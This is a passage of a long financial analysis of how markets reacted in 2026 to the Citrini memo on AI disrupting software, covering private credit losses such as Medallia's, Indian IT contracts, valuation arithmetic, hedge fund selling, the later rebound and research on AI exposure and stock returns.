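On these estimates, each fund could have paid its new requests in full without a queue. Blue Owl and Blackstone both say many of their requests were repeats. 金融界's *黑石私募信贷基金第四季度回购申请预估37亿美元 环比降13%* (2026) puts Blackstone's latest requests at $3.7 billion, of which Blackstone will pay about 55%.

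The gap between Blue Owl's two funds is good evidence that investors now care about software. The same company manages both, so distrust of Blue Owl can't explain why requests at the technology fund were more than twice as high. But the technology fund's 39% request rate probably overstates how many investors want to leave. Because the fund limits withdrawals to 5%, it pays only about 13 cents of each dollar requested, so an investor who wants 10% of her money has to ask for more than 75%.

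Withdrawal limits slow a run, but a fund that pays out 5% every quarter still loses about 19% of its shares in a year. Avalos and colleagues cite research by Fang, Goldstein and Zeng, who find that cash and loan repayments usually don't cover such withdrawals for long. New investors could make up the difference, but sales of new shares in Blackstone's fund were still weak in December. Glenn Schorr, an analyst at Evercore, told KSL that the shortage of new money may now be a more lasting problem than withdrawals.

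Investors hadn't turned against every lender. At a Goldman Sachs fund, withdrawal requests fell to 2% of shares in the third quarter, and investors put in about $400 million of new money.

### Medallia

Medallia sells software that companies use to collect and analyse customers' opinions. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo bought it with borrowed money, and the lenders took it over in June 2026 (Giovacco, 2026, *US Private Credit*). Octus' *PIK, Nonaccrual, Swap* (2026) ranks the takeover among the largest restructurings ever attempted in private credit.

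Medallia's loan lost value much as software loans do in the Citrini memo, where fund managers lower their valuations gradually, from 100 cents on the dollar to 92 and then 85, long after stock investors have given up hope. One Blackstone fund valued its Medallia loan at 87 cents in June 2025. On 25 February 2026, three days after the note appeared, Blackstone said it had cut this to about 78, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone Private Debt Fund Sees More Stress in Software Asset* (2026). With Intelligence's *Thoma Bravo hands Medallia to lenders* (2026) found from official filings that the average across lenders later fell to 61.2 cents. That is close to the 58 cents that Citrini imagined for Zendesk, and it came more than a year earlier than in the memo's scenario.

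It is doubtful that AI caused Medallia's problems. Blackstone blamed the way the company had been run and said AI wasn't the cause, according to Private Equity Wire (2026). Blackstone would have reason to say this either way, because blaming AI would cast doubt on its other software loans. But the timing supports its account, since the first lenders cut their valuations in mid-2025, months before Anthropic released the office tools that frightened investors. Medallia's yearly interest had also grown to exceed its earnings, which can ruin a company on its own.

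At 61.2 cents on the dollar, lenders would lose about $1.1 billion on Medallia's $2.8 billion of debt. Octus puts the loss to Thoma Bravo and its co-investors at roughly $5 billion. This fits the argument in GlobalCapital's *In the software meltdown, it's not the liquidity, stupid* that people worried about software should worry more about private equity than private credit.

Blackstone's flagship fund held more than $1.1 billion of the debt, the largest share. A 39% loss on that is about $430 million, roughly 1% of its investors' money. Investors could absorb one such loss but not dozens. Each loss would also hit several BDCs, because they often lend to the same companies. Nine had lent to Medallia, and Avalos and colleagues find that about 60% of BDCs' software lending goes to companies that borrow from at least seven of them.

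### Other defaults, and the loans due by 2028

Official counts understate software defaults because lenders and rating agencies define software companies differently. Fitch reported a record 9.2% default rate in private credit for 2025 but no defaults in software, according to Reuters' *US private credit defaults hit record 9.2%* (2026). But Fitch classifies many software companies by the industry they serve, so a seller of hospital software may count as healthcare. Advisor Perspectives' *Private Credit Should Worry About a Singularity in Software Debt* (2026) reports that BDCs had labelled at least 250 software loans, worth more than $9 billion, as loans to other kinds of business. Fitch attributed the defaults it found mainly to high interest rates.

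At Blue Owl Technology Finance, a fund that specialises in such loans, very few borrowers had stopped paying by the autumn. Loans on which it no longer expected full interest made up 0.6% of its software lending by cost but 0.1% by current value, so it expected to recover only a small part of what it had lent to these companies. Its typical borrower's revenue had grown steadily for four quarters.

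Software companies face a harder test when their loans fall due. Few can repay the whole sum from savings, so they borrow again, and the new lender has to believe that customers will keep subscribing for the next five years. A company that can't find a new lender can fail even if it has kept all its customers. Planview, which sells software for planning projects, looked for a new loan in 2026 and couldn't get one from private lenders, according to Octus' *Planview Unable to Secure Private Credit for Refinancing*. The price of its existing $1.3 billion loan, due in 2027, fell from 99 cents on the dollar at the start of January to 77 cents.

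Lenders have generally become more selective. Vukelj (2026), in *Private Credit*, reports that direct loans to software companies owned by private equity are declining, with a few exceptions. Blue Owl's managers expect the hardest loan renewals around 2028. They think stronger borrowers will get more time on stricter terms, while weaker ones will have to pay off much of their debt or their owners will have to hand them over to lenders, as Thoma Bravo did with one of its companies.

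### Could losses bring down an insurer?

The financial crash Citrini describes would happen only if the losses reached life insurers. An invented example gives an idea of how large those losses would have to be. An insurer has $100 billion of investments and owes its policyholders $92 billion, which leaves $8 billion of its own capital. It has put 30% of its investments into private loans, and 19% of those loans went to software companies, as in the BIS estimate, for a total of $5.7 billion.

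If one in five of these loans fell to Medallia's 61.2 cents on the dollar, the insurer would lose about $440 million, or less than 6% of its capital. If they all did, it would lose $2.2 billion, more than a quarter of its capital, and regulators would probably step in. Citrini's story therefore works only if nearly the whole software industry collapses or regulators suddenly demand more capital against some of the insurers' private loans, as they do in the memo.

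GlobalCapital adds that banks have lent only limited amounts to private-credit funds, so trouble at the funds is unlikely to spread to the banks. Avalos and colleagues are less confident, because business development companies must publish every loan they hold but most other private lenders disclose far less. Outsiders cannot easily trace what those lenders owe to banks and to each other.

### Programmers' hours in India

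TCS, Infosys and Wipro write, test and maintain programs for companies abroad. They have traditionally charged for programmers' time or quoted a fixed price based on the hours they expect the work to take. If a coding agent does part of the work, the client needs fewer of those hours, much as a client with fewer employees needs fewer software seats.

How much the supplier loses depends on the contract. Suppose a project takes 100 programmers a year, and the supplier charges $30 an hour and pays $20. AI tools costing $200,000 then let 60 people do the same work. (All the figures are invented.)

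| Contract | Client pays | Supplier's costs | Supplier keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $6.0 million | $4.0 million | $2.0 million |
| By the hour, with AI | $3.6 million | $2.6 million | $1.0 million |
| Fixed price, with AI | $6.0 million | $2.6 million | $3.4 million |
| Fixed price, after the client negotiates a 25% discount | $4.5 million | $2.6 million | $1.9 million |

A supplier with fixed-price contracts gains from AI until its clients renew, but one that bills by the hour immediately loses 40% of its revenue and needs two-thirds more projects to replace it. Some new projects are likely, because cheaper programming makes it worthwhile to replace old systems, such as those written in COBOL, that clients had put up with for decades. At IBM's consulting business, growth in AI projects has only made up for the loss of other work, which gives a rough idea of the balance so far.

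The fear reached IT companies like India's on 23 February. Shares of the IT sellers in Gong's study, which include the Indian firms' competitors Accenture and Cognizant, fell unusually far as a group that day. Anthropic's COBOL post may have contributed as much to the fall as the Citrini note.

In Citrini's scenario, clients cancel their contracts altogether rather than just paying for fewer hours. But a bank that cancels still needs someone to decide what its software should do, test it and answer for it when payments fail. The memo's assumed price for coding agents, no more than the price of the electricity they use, is also doubtful. The companies that sell them would earn almost nothing at that price, yet in the memo AI companies and their owners grow enormously rich.

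In the memo, the International Monetary Fund is in preliminary talks with India's government by early 2028. The rupee's 18% fall would also help India's IT exporters, though Citrini treats it only as damage. They earn dollars and pay most of their staff in rupees, so an hour of work that used to cost them $20 would cost $16.40. That could save contracts where a client is comparing Indian programmers with American ones, but it would do little for contracts that an AI agent can take over completely.

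In Citrini's timeline, the cancellations speed up during 2027. The Indian companies' revenue and staff numbers for that year should show whether they or their clients are getting the savings from AI. If revenue holds up while staff numbers fall, the companies are keeping much of the savings, but if revenue falls just as fast, their clients are getting them.

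## Was the fall a sound revaluation or an overreaction?

Investors had good reason to mark software shares down in early 2026, and a modest change in expectations is enough to explain the size of the fall on Monday 23 February. They were much worse at choosing which companies to sell. CrowdStrike lost 9.8% that day, yet by October its share price had more than doubled since the start of the year. The software ETF was by then about 38% above its level before the Citrini note. Most of its recovery since April came from renewed confidence in profits many years away, and 2026 results can't show whether that confidence is better founded than the earlier fear.

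### How a story about 2028 can lower a price today

An investor who expects buyers to pay less for a share in 2028 will pay less for it now. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year and 5% more every year after that, and investors require a return of 10%. By the formula for a steadily growing stream of cash, it is worth 1 / (0.10 − 0.05), or $20. The fraction of this value that comes from payments after year ten is

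((1 + g) / (1 + r))^10 = (1.05 / 1.10)^10 ≈ 0.63,

which is about $12.56.

Suppose investors start to think the company might pay nothing after year ten. Each percentage point increase in that probability lowers the price by about 0.63%, so a fall of 4.7%, like the software ETF's on 23 February, requires an increase of only about 7.5 points. The table compares this with the 34% loss that JPMorgan measured between software's peak and early February. Any one of the three changes would be enough by itself.

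| What investors change their minds about | For a 4.7% fall | For a 34% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company pays nothing after year ten | Up 7.5 points | Up 54 points |
| Chance that payments after year ten halve | Up 15 points | Impossible (more than 100 points) |
| Expected growth | From 5% to 4.75% | From 5% to 2.4% |

Monday's fall looks modest in every row of the table. The 34% loss looks extreme if investors feared that software companies would disappear, but much less so if they feared that growth would halve. The fear of seat compression is about growth, so pointing out that Salesforce will still exist in 2036 isn't enough to answer it.

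Investors who cut a price by 4.7% are far from certain that the scenario will happen, although Fortune quotes Frank Flight of Citadel Securities mocking people who drew "significant certainty" from a scenario on Substack. Van Geelen put the chance of his scenario at 10–15%. If the scenario meant no payments after year ten, someone who had never considered it and then accepted that figure would cut the price by 6% to 9%. The appropriate cut was probably smaller, because ServiceNow is still winning new business in the memo, and few investors can have been considering the danger for the first time by late February.

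### Can a text change the odds without new facts?

Krugman writes that the note contained no new facts and that AI's threat to many businesses was "hardly news". If investors already knew everything in it, share prices should already have reflected it. He accepts that whole industries can vanish quickly. Video rental stores were everywhere in 2005, and streaming wiped them out within a few years. But an essay isn't evidence that the same is about to happen again.

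People can know several facts without connecting them, though. In February investors knew that coding agents had improved and that American Express depends on well-paid professionals. Citrini connected the two. A reader who hadn't made that connection learned something about American Express, but much less about Datadog or Salesforce, because investors had been arguing about AI and software for weeks. The note was therefore a better reason to sell card companies than software companies.

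It may still not have justified American Express's 7.2% fall. In the example, a fall of that size requires the probability that the company pays nothing after year ten to rise by 11.5 percentage points. Investors would have had to accept most of van Geelen's 10–15% in a single day, along with a worse outcome for American Express than the one in the memo. But lowering their expected growth rate from 5% to 4.6% would have produced the same fall, and that is a small change to make in response to a memo about professionals losing their jobs. Since either change could explain the fall, its size alone doesn't show whether investors overreacted.

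Finance economists didn't settle the question either. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a poll of the centre's expert panel on whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the share prices of companies with many white-collar employees. After weighting by the experts' confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. Anil Kashyap, an economist at the centre, thought Citrini assumed large organisations would react far faster than they plausibly could.

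The panel was asked about employers, not the companies that sell them software, so its answers are only a rough guide. When most experts take neither side, an investor can reasonably change an estimate by a few points after reading a persuasive essay. But nearly three times as many experts disagreed as agreed, so the panel gives little support for lowering it.

### Who was selling

Hedge funds, which invest for institutions and wealthy people and often bet on falling prices, had been selling for weeks before the Citrini note. Goldman Sachs can see much of this selling because its prime brokerage lends the funds money and shares. The table uses Goldman's figures, as reported by Fortune (2026), Asianet Newsable, Hedgeweek and Mackenzie (2026) in *US software stocks to keep rebounding, says Goldman Sachs prime brokerage note*.

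| Period | What hedge funds did |
|---|---|
| 1 January to early February | Cut their net exposure to software from 7% to 4.2%, a record low |
| 30 January to 5 February | Sold more individual US shares short than in any week since 2016 |
| Week to 19 February | Sold shares worldwide at the fastest rate since April 2025, financial shares most of all |
| Week of 23 February | Held bets against software as large as any on Goldman's records |

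Some investors probably sold without much analysis. Vlastelica and Ford describe investors' mood that month as "shoot first, ask questions later". About two weeks before the note, Sosnick had noticed that investors, who had spent most of the previous three years looking for companies that AI would help, were now looking for companies it might ruin. Investors looking for losers will find plausible ones in almost any industry, which helps explain how a former karaoke company could frighten investors in freight.

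Buyers also had a reason to wait until software shares stopped falling on AI headlines. A fund manager who thought ServiceNow was cheap on Monday could lose money by buying it if Anthropic announced another product on Tuesday. When enough buyers wait, even moderate selling can push prices down a long way.

Other sellers were more selective. Hedgeweek reports that short sellers, who made $24 billion on software shares early in the year, were increasingly targeting companies with basic automation or workflow products, where revenue looked most vulnerable to AI. They made many of these bets weeks before the note, so it can't have prompted them.

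Short sellers also make the quick rebound harder to interpret. They have to buy the shares back eventually, and a rising price costs them money. When an unusual number of funds are short, a small rise can push some of them into buying, which raises the price further. The software ETF's recovery by Wednesday may therefore have come partly from short sellers buying to limit their losses, and it doesn't prove that investors had changed their minds about AI.

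Crowded positions may have affected card companies' shares too. Hazeltree's *Hedge Funds Short Enterprise Software Stocks Amid AI SaaS-pocalypse* (2026) ranks Mastercard among the three large companies that hedge funds in the Americas most commonly held in February. When so many funds own the same share, selling by a few could move its price. But the note appeared that same month and Mastercard still ranked near the top, so hedge funds don't seem to have abandoned it.

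By spring it was much harder to blame the fall on panic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman Sachs just ran some ugly numbers on the SaaSPocalypse*, reports that at the start of the second quarter hedge funds had a smaller share of their holdings in software than at any time since 2019. Mutual funds' share in software, excluding Microsoft, was further below their benchmarks than at any time since 2012. Hedge funds were taking more risk than usual overall, so they weren't leaving the market. They had deliberately moved money from software to chipmakers, with months to consider it. But software shares reached their lowest price of the year in April, so both groups held unusually little software just before the recovery.

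### Are viral essays a danger to markets?

Some commentators worried more about what had moved Monday's prices than about whether those prices were right. Michael O'Rourke was amazed that a work of fiction could shake a market that had barely reacted to real bad news. But the S&P 500 fell only 1.0% and had recovered the loss by Wednesday.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, argues that viral texts could help cause a crash. Individual investors, many of them using their phones, traded a record $5.4 trillion of shares and ETFs in 2025. He quotes Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management: "people judge through the sensationalized media output of their smartphone". Lichtenberg also cites Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics, who fears that a sudden fall in share prices could damage an already vulnerable economy.

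Donovan's example is about shoppers, who notice when groceries and electricity get more expensive but not when televisions get cheaper. Lichtenberg extends the point to investors. Some people surely sold because of what they saw on their phones, but the best-documented selling in February came from hedge funds.

Monday's fall also did very little economic damage. Goldman Sachs estimated that a 10% fall in share prices lasting through the second quarter would reduce US economic growth by about half a percentage point. In proportion, a 1% fall lasting that long would reduce growth by about 0.05 points, and Monday's fall lasted two days.

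In *Is the Citrini effect a bigger threat to sell side research*, the finance writer Rupak Ghose (2026) asks whether independent writers threaten the research that investment banks provide to their clients. He had thought bank analysts were fairly safe because they had formal training, demanding clients who checked their work, and close ties to the largest fund managers, but the reaction to Citrini made him doubt this. Commentators have wrongly credited him with asking whether newsletters now threaten markets more than AI does.

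His list suggests why a viral note could be riskier than a bank's report. Fewer people check it before it reaches the public, so readers are more likely to find mistakes after prices have already moved. In this case, Citadel Securities and several economists published replies within days.

A writer who profits from the reaction is a more serious danger. Alap Shah co-wrote a story about AI disrupting companies while his fund was betting against companies he expected AI to disrupt. He may have made those bets because he believed the story. But someone less honest could choose the bets first and write a story to suit them, and the label "scenario, not a prediction" would make it hard to prove anything in the story false.

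In *How Dangerous Is This Market?*, Greenberg relays a different argument, that investors embraced wild stories to justify selling, just as they had the year before to justify buying Nvidia. If that is right, they would have found another excuse to sell without the Citrini note, and the price before a fall is as suspect as the price after it. In October 2025, investors were valuing almost every technology company as a winner, so some of the later loss in software shares was probably a correction.

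### Software shares from March to October

Prices should have recovered if Monday's fall was an overreaction, and stayed down if investors had learned something real. Whether they recovered depends on the date used for comparison.

The software ETF's April and October prices come from *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026), and its August price comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *IGV Archives*. Figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from these prices and reported percentage changes.

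| Date | Software ETF | Change from 20 Feb | S&P 500 | Change from 20 Feb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Feb | About $81 | | 6,910 | |
| 23 Feb | About $77 | −4.7% | 6,838 | −1.0% |
| 25 Feb | About $81 | About 0% | 6,946 | +0.5% |
| 13 Apr | About $79 | About −3% | About 6,880 | About −0.4% |
| Late Aug | $101.85 | About +26% | 7,670 | +11% |
| 12 Oct | $111.31 | About +38% | About 7,807 | About +13% |

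On 25 February the fall looked like a brief panic. In April the ETF was slightly below its level before the note, which seemed to justify selling. By October, selling on 23 February had proved an expensive mistake. None of these prices measures the effect of the note alone, because a war with Iran also unsettled markets that spring and companies' demand for AI agents grew very quickly.

*US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) reported in October that several analysts now thought the fear had been largely overstated. The S&P 500 software index had lost more than 26% between late January and April. It began to recover in late June, helped by strong results and partnerships with AI companies, and the third quarter was its best since 2020. Rebecca Wettemann of the research firm Valoir said the damage predicted during the rout "didn't happen anywhere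 near as fast" as some on Wall Street had expected.

Analysts had also become more optimistic about profits. At the end of March they expected software companies' earnings to grow 13.8% in 2026, and by October they expected 20.6%. Ehsan nevertheless attributes most of the rally to investors paying more for each dollar of expected profit, and the figures support him. Raising the growth forecast from 13.8% to 20.6% raises expected profit for 2026 by only 6%, while the ETF rose 41%. The price of each dollar of expected profit must have risen by about a third. (This is rough, because the forecasts cover a different set of software companies and start two weeks earlier.)

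In the $20 example, the price rises by a third if the chance of no payments after year ten drops from 50% to 14%. Investors changed their opinion of the distant future almost as sharply when prices rose as when they fell, and the year's results justify only a small part of the change. This is the main reason not to treat October's price as proof that February's was wrong.

The selling of cybersecurity shares is much easier to call a mistake. Investors sold them after Anthropic announced a tool for finding weaknesses in code, but AI made companies spend more on security. Jose reports that shares in CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had all at least doubled in price during the year.

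Many people doubted the recovery while it was happening. Investors withdrew $700 million from the IGV ETF in one trading session, shortly before the data company Snowflake published its results (Ehsan, 2026, *Investors Pulled $700 Million From IGV Hours Before Snowflake Reignited Software*). In early September the fund was still down for the year.

The October price also makes the recovery look more secure than it was. ServiceNow and Salesforce both fell heavily after their autumn results, and the S&P 500 was also lower by early December. The ETF had probably lost part of its gain by then. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres might make AI coding a bigger threat.

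### IBM, DoorDash and American Express

Individual companies' share prices are an even worse test than the ETF's. IBM's shares fell more in July, over customers' spending on data-centre equipment, than they had after the COBOL post, so comparing its February and December prices would give little evidence of whether investors had overreacted to the post.

Even without a fall like that, ordinary price movements create a similar problem for DoorDash and American Express. Suppose a share typically moves 2% in a day, and one day's movement tells you nothing about the next. There were about 200 trading days between the note and early December. Over that time its price would typically drift by

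2% × √200 ≈ 28%

in one direction or the other. Even if the note had permanently cut both companies' prices by the 7% or so that they lost on 23 February, the effect would be lost in the ordinary drift by December. Their next few years of profits will be a better guide, because the memo's claims are about delivery margins and card fees.

### The boom Citrini nearly got right

In Citrini's scenario, the S&P 500 nearly reaches 8,000 in October 2026. The real index came close. It was at about 7,807 in the middle of that month, roughly four-fifths of the way from its level before the note to 8,000. It closed at 7,587 on 30 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI stocks just logged their 7th-worst two-year selloff* (2026). Der Stieg's *Beneath the Index* (2026) reports that it was down to 7,297 by 4 December.

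The market has fallen 6.5% since the middle of October, the month when it peaks in Citrini's memo. Falls of that size are common, and this one had a different cause from the crash in the memo. Shares in companies that profit from AI set a record on 6 October, and the analyst Jim Bianco ranks their fall on 30 October as the seventh-largest in two years. Investors were again doubting the AI boom, whereas in the memo AI keeps succeeding and the harm it does brings the market down.

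The index came close to the level in Citrini's memo, but this does little to support the memo's account of how the economy would develop, because the productivity boom that lifts share prices in the memo hadn't arrived.

### Do share prices reflect exposure to AI?

Researchers have started to measure whether investors treat companies differently according to how AI might affect them. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) use a β much like the one in the study of agents and job adverts, which Borri also co-wrote, but theirs covers all AI use on OpenRouter instead of only use by agents. They combined growth in tokens, spending and active users into one index, and sorted companies into fifths by β.

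Between January 2024 and April 2026, the fifth with the highest β beat the fifth with the lowest by an average of 0.604% a week, which compounds to about 37% a year. The gap was still 0.343% a week when the researchers left out weeks in which leading AI companies released new models, so investors weren't reacting only to those releases.

The researchers suggest two explanations. Shares with a high β may be riskier, so investors demand a higher return to hold them. Or investors may have kept revising their expectations about which companies AI would help and which it would hurt. The second seems more likely to explain most of the gap, since 37% a year is far more than investors usually earn for taking extra risk.

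The companies that had done best from AI kept outperforming, which suggests that prices were adjusting too slowly. If investors had usually overreacted to AI, those companies should have lagged afterwards. This pattern supports the February sellers, but the data end in April 2026, near the low for software, and leave out the recovery.

The pattern across industries fits Citrini's story less well. Retailers had the most positive exposure to growth in AI use, but in the memo AI ruins them by taking away their customers' incomes. Amazon, which also rents out computing for AI, may account for some of this.

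*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) used news coverage rather than data on AI use. Shen sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk and tested whether shares more sensitive to each type earned different returns. Returns differed reliably only for the type labelled "misinformation", which mostly tracked news about AI laws and policy. The type that includes job losses showed no reliable effect.

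That result is compatible with either view of the February selling. Investors may have ignored the danger to jobs until the scare, in which case some fall in prices was justified. Or they may have been right that the danger wouldn't much affect share prices. The test also combines job losses with inequality, energy use and pollution. These could affect companies in opposite ways and hide a real effect.

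*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) offers a theory of why small fears can have large effects on prices. Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, though AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from his outline. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI that raises the economy's total consumption by half but cuts ordinary investors' consumption by a quarter. With the model's settings, a dollar is worth about three times as much to investors after such a loss, because they are poorer. AI shares do well after a leap, so investors buy them as insurance. A 1% yearly chance of a leap roughly doubles the price of AI shares, per dollar of dividends, compared with other shares.

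The model is consistent with the gap between chip and software shares in 2026. By early October the main index of US chipmakers had risen 87.5% for the year and the software index only 5%. But people who simply expected chipmakers to earn more would have bought the same shares, so the gap isn't evidence that investors were insuring themselves. The model does show that a large response to an unlikely story can be rational, provided that investors themselves would be poorer if it came true.

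### Citrini's change of view in November

By November, Citrini was recommending some older software companies. In *State of the Themes*, Citrini (2026) reorganised its model portfolio and added a group called "Boomer Software: SaaS Survivors". It still thought that AI competition was harming software as a whole, according to MarketWatch's *Research firm declares 'end of the AI trade as we know it'* (2026). Buying the likely survivors is consistent with that view and with van Geelen's remark in February that he expected companies holding a business's central records to rebound.

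Citrini had changed its mind more about spending on AI. In the February memo, companies keep buying AI even in a recession. By November, the largest AI companies' actual spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, already more than in the memo. MarketWatch reports that yearly revenue from AI was only about a fifth of that. Citrini concluded that growth in spending had peaked and that the bigger risk was now disappointment.

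A price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, which began in the summer, added to Citrini's doubts. The firm took it as a sign that customers saw the leading models as interchangeable. Cheap, interchangeable AI would help software companies that build it into their products and hurt the companies that spent heavily to create it. Investors who sold ServiceNow to buy chipmakers in the spring would then have been wrong both to sell and to buy.

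Citrini's portfolio had returned 257% since May 2023, more than two and a half times as much as the S&P 500. That is an impressive record, but Citrini itself says that a rising market produced much of the early gains. A firm that did well from the AI boom may also be no better than others at judging when the boom will end.

On 5 November, the day after Citrini published its new view, South Korea's main share index fell 5% as investors sold chipmakers, while Hong Kong's rose 3.6%. MarketWatch wrote that Asian markets reflected the shift in Citrini's report, but did not say that the report had caused the moves. The Democrats had also just won the US midterm elections, which gave investors another reason to sell chipmakers because data centres were likely to become harder and more expensive to build.
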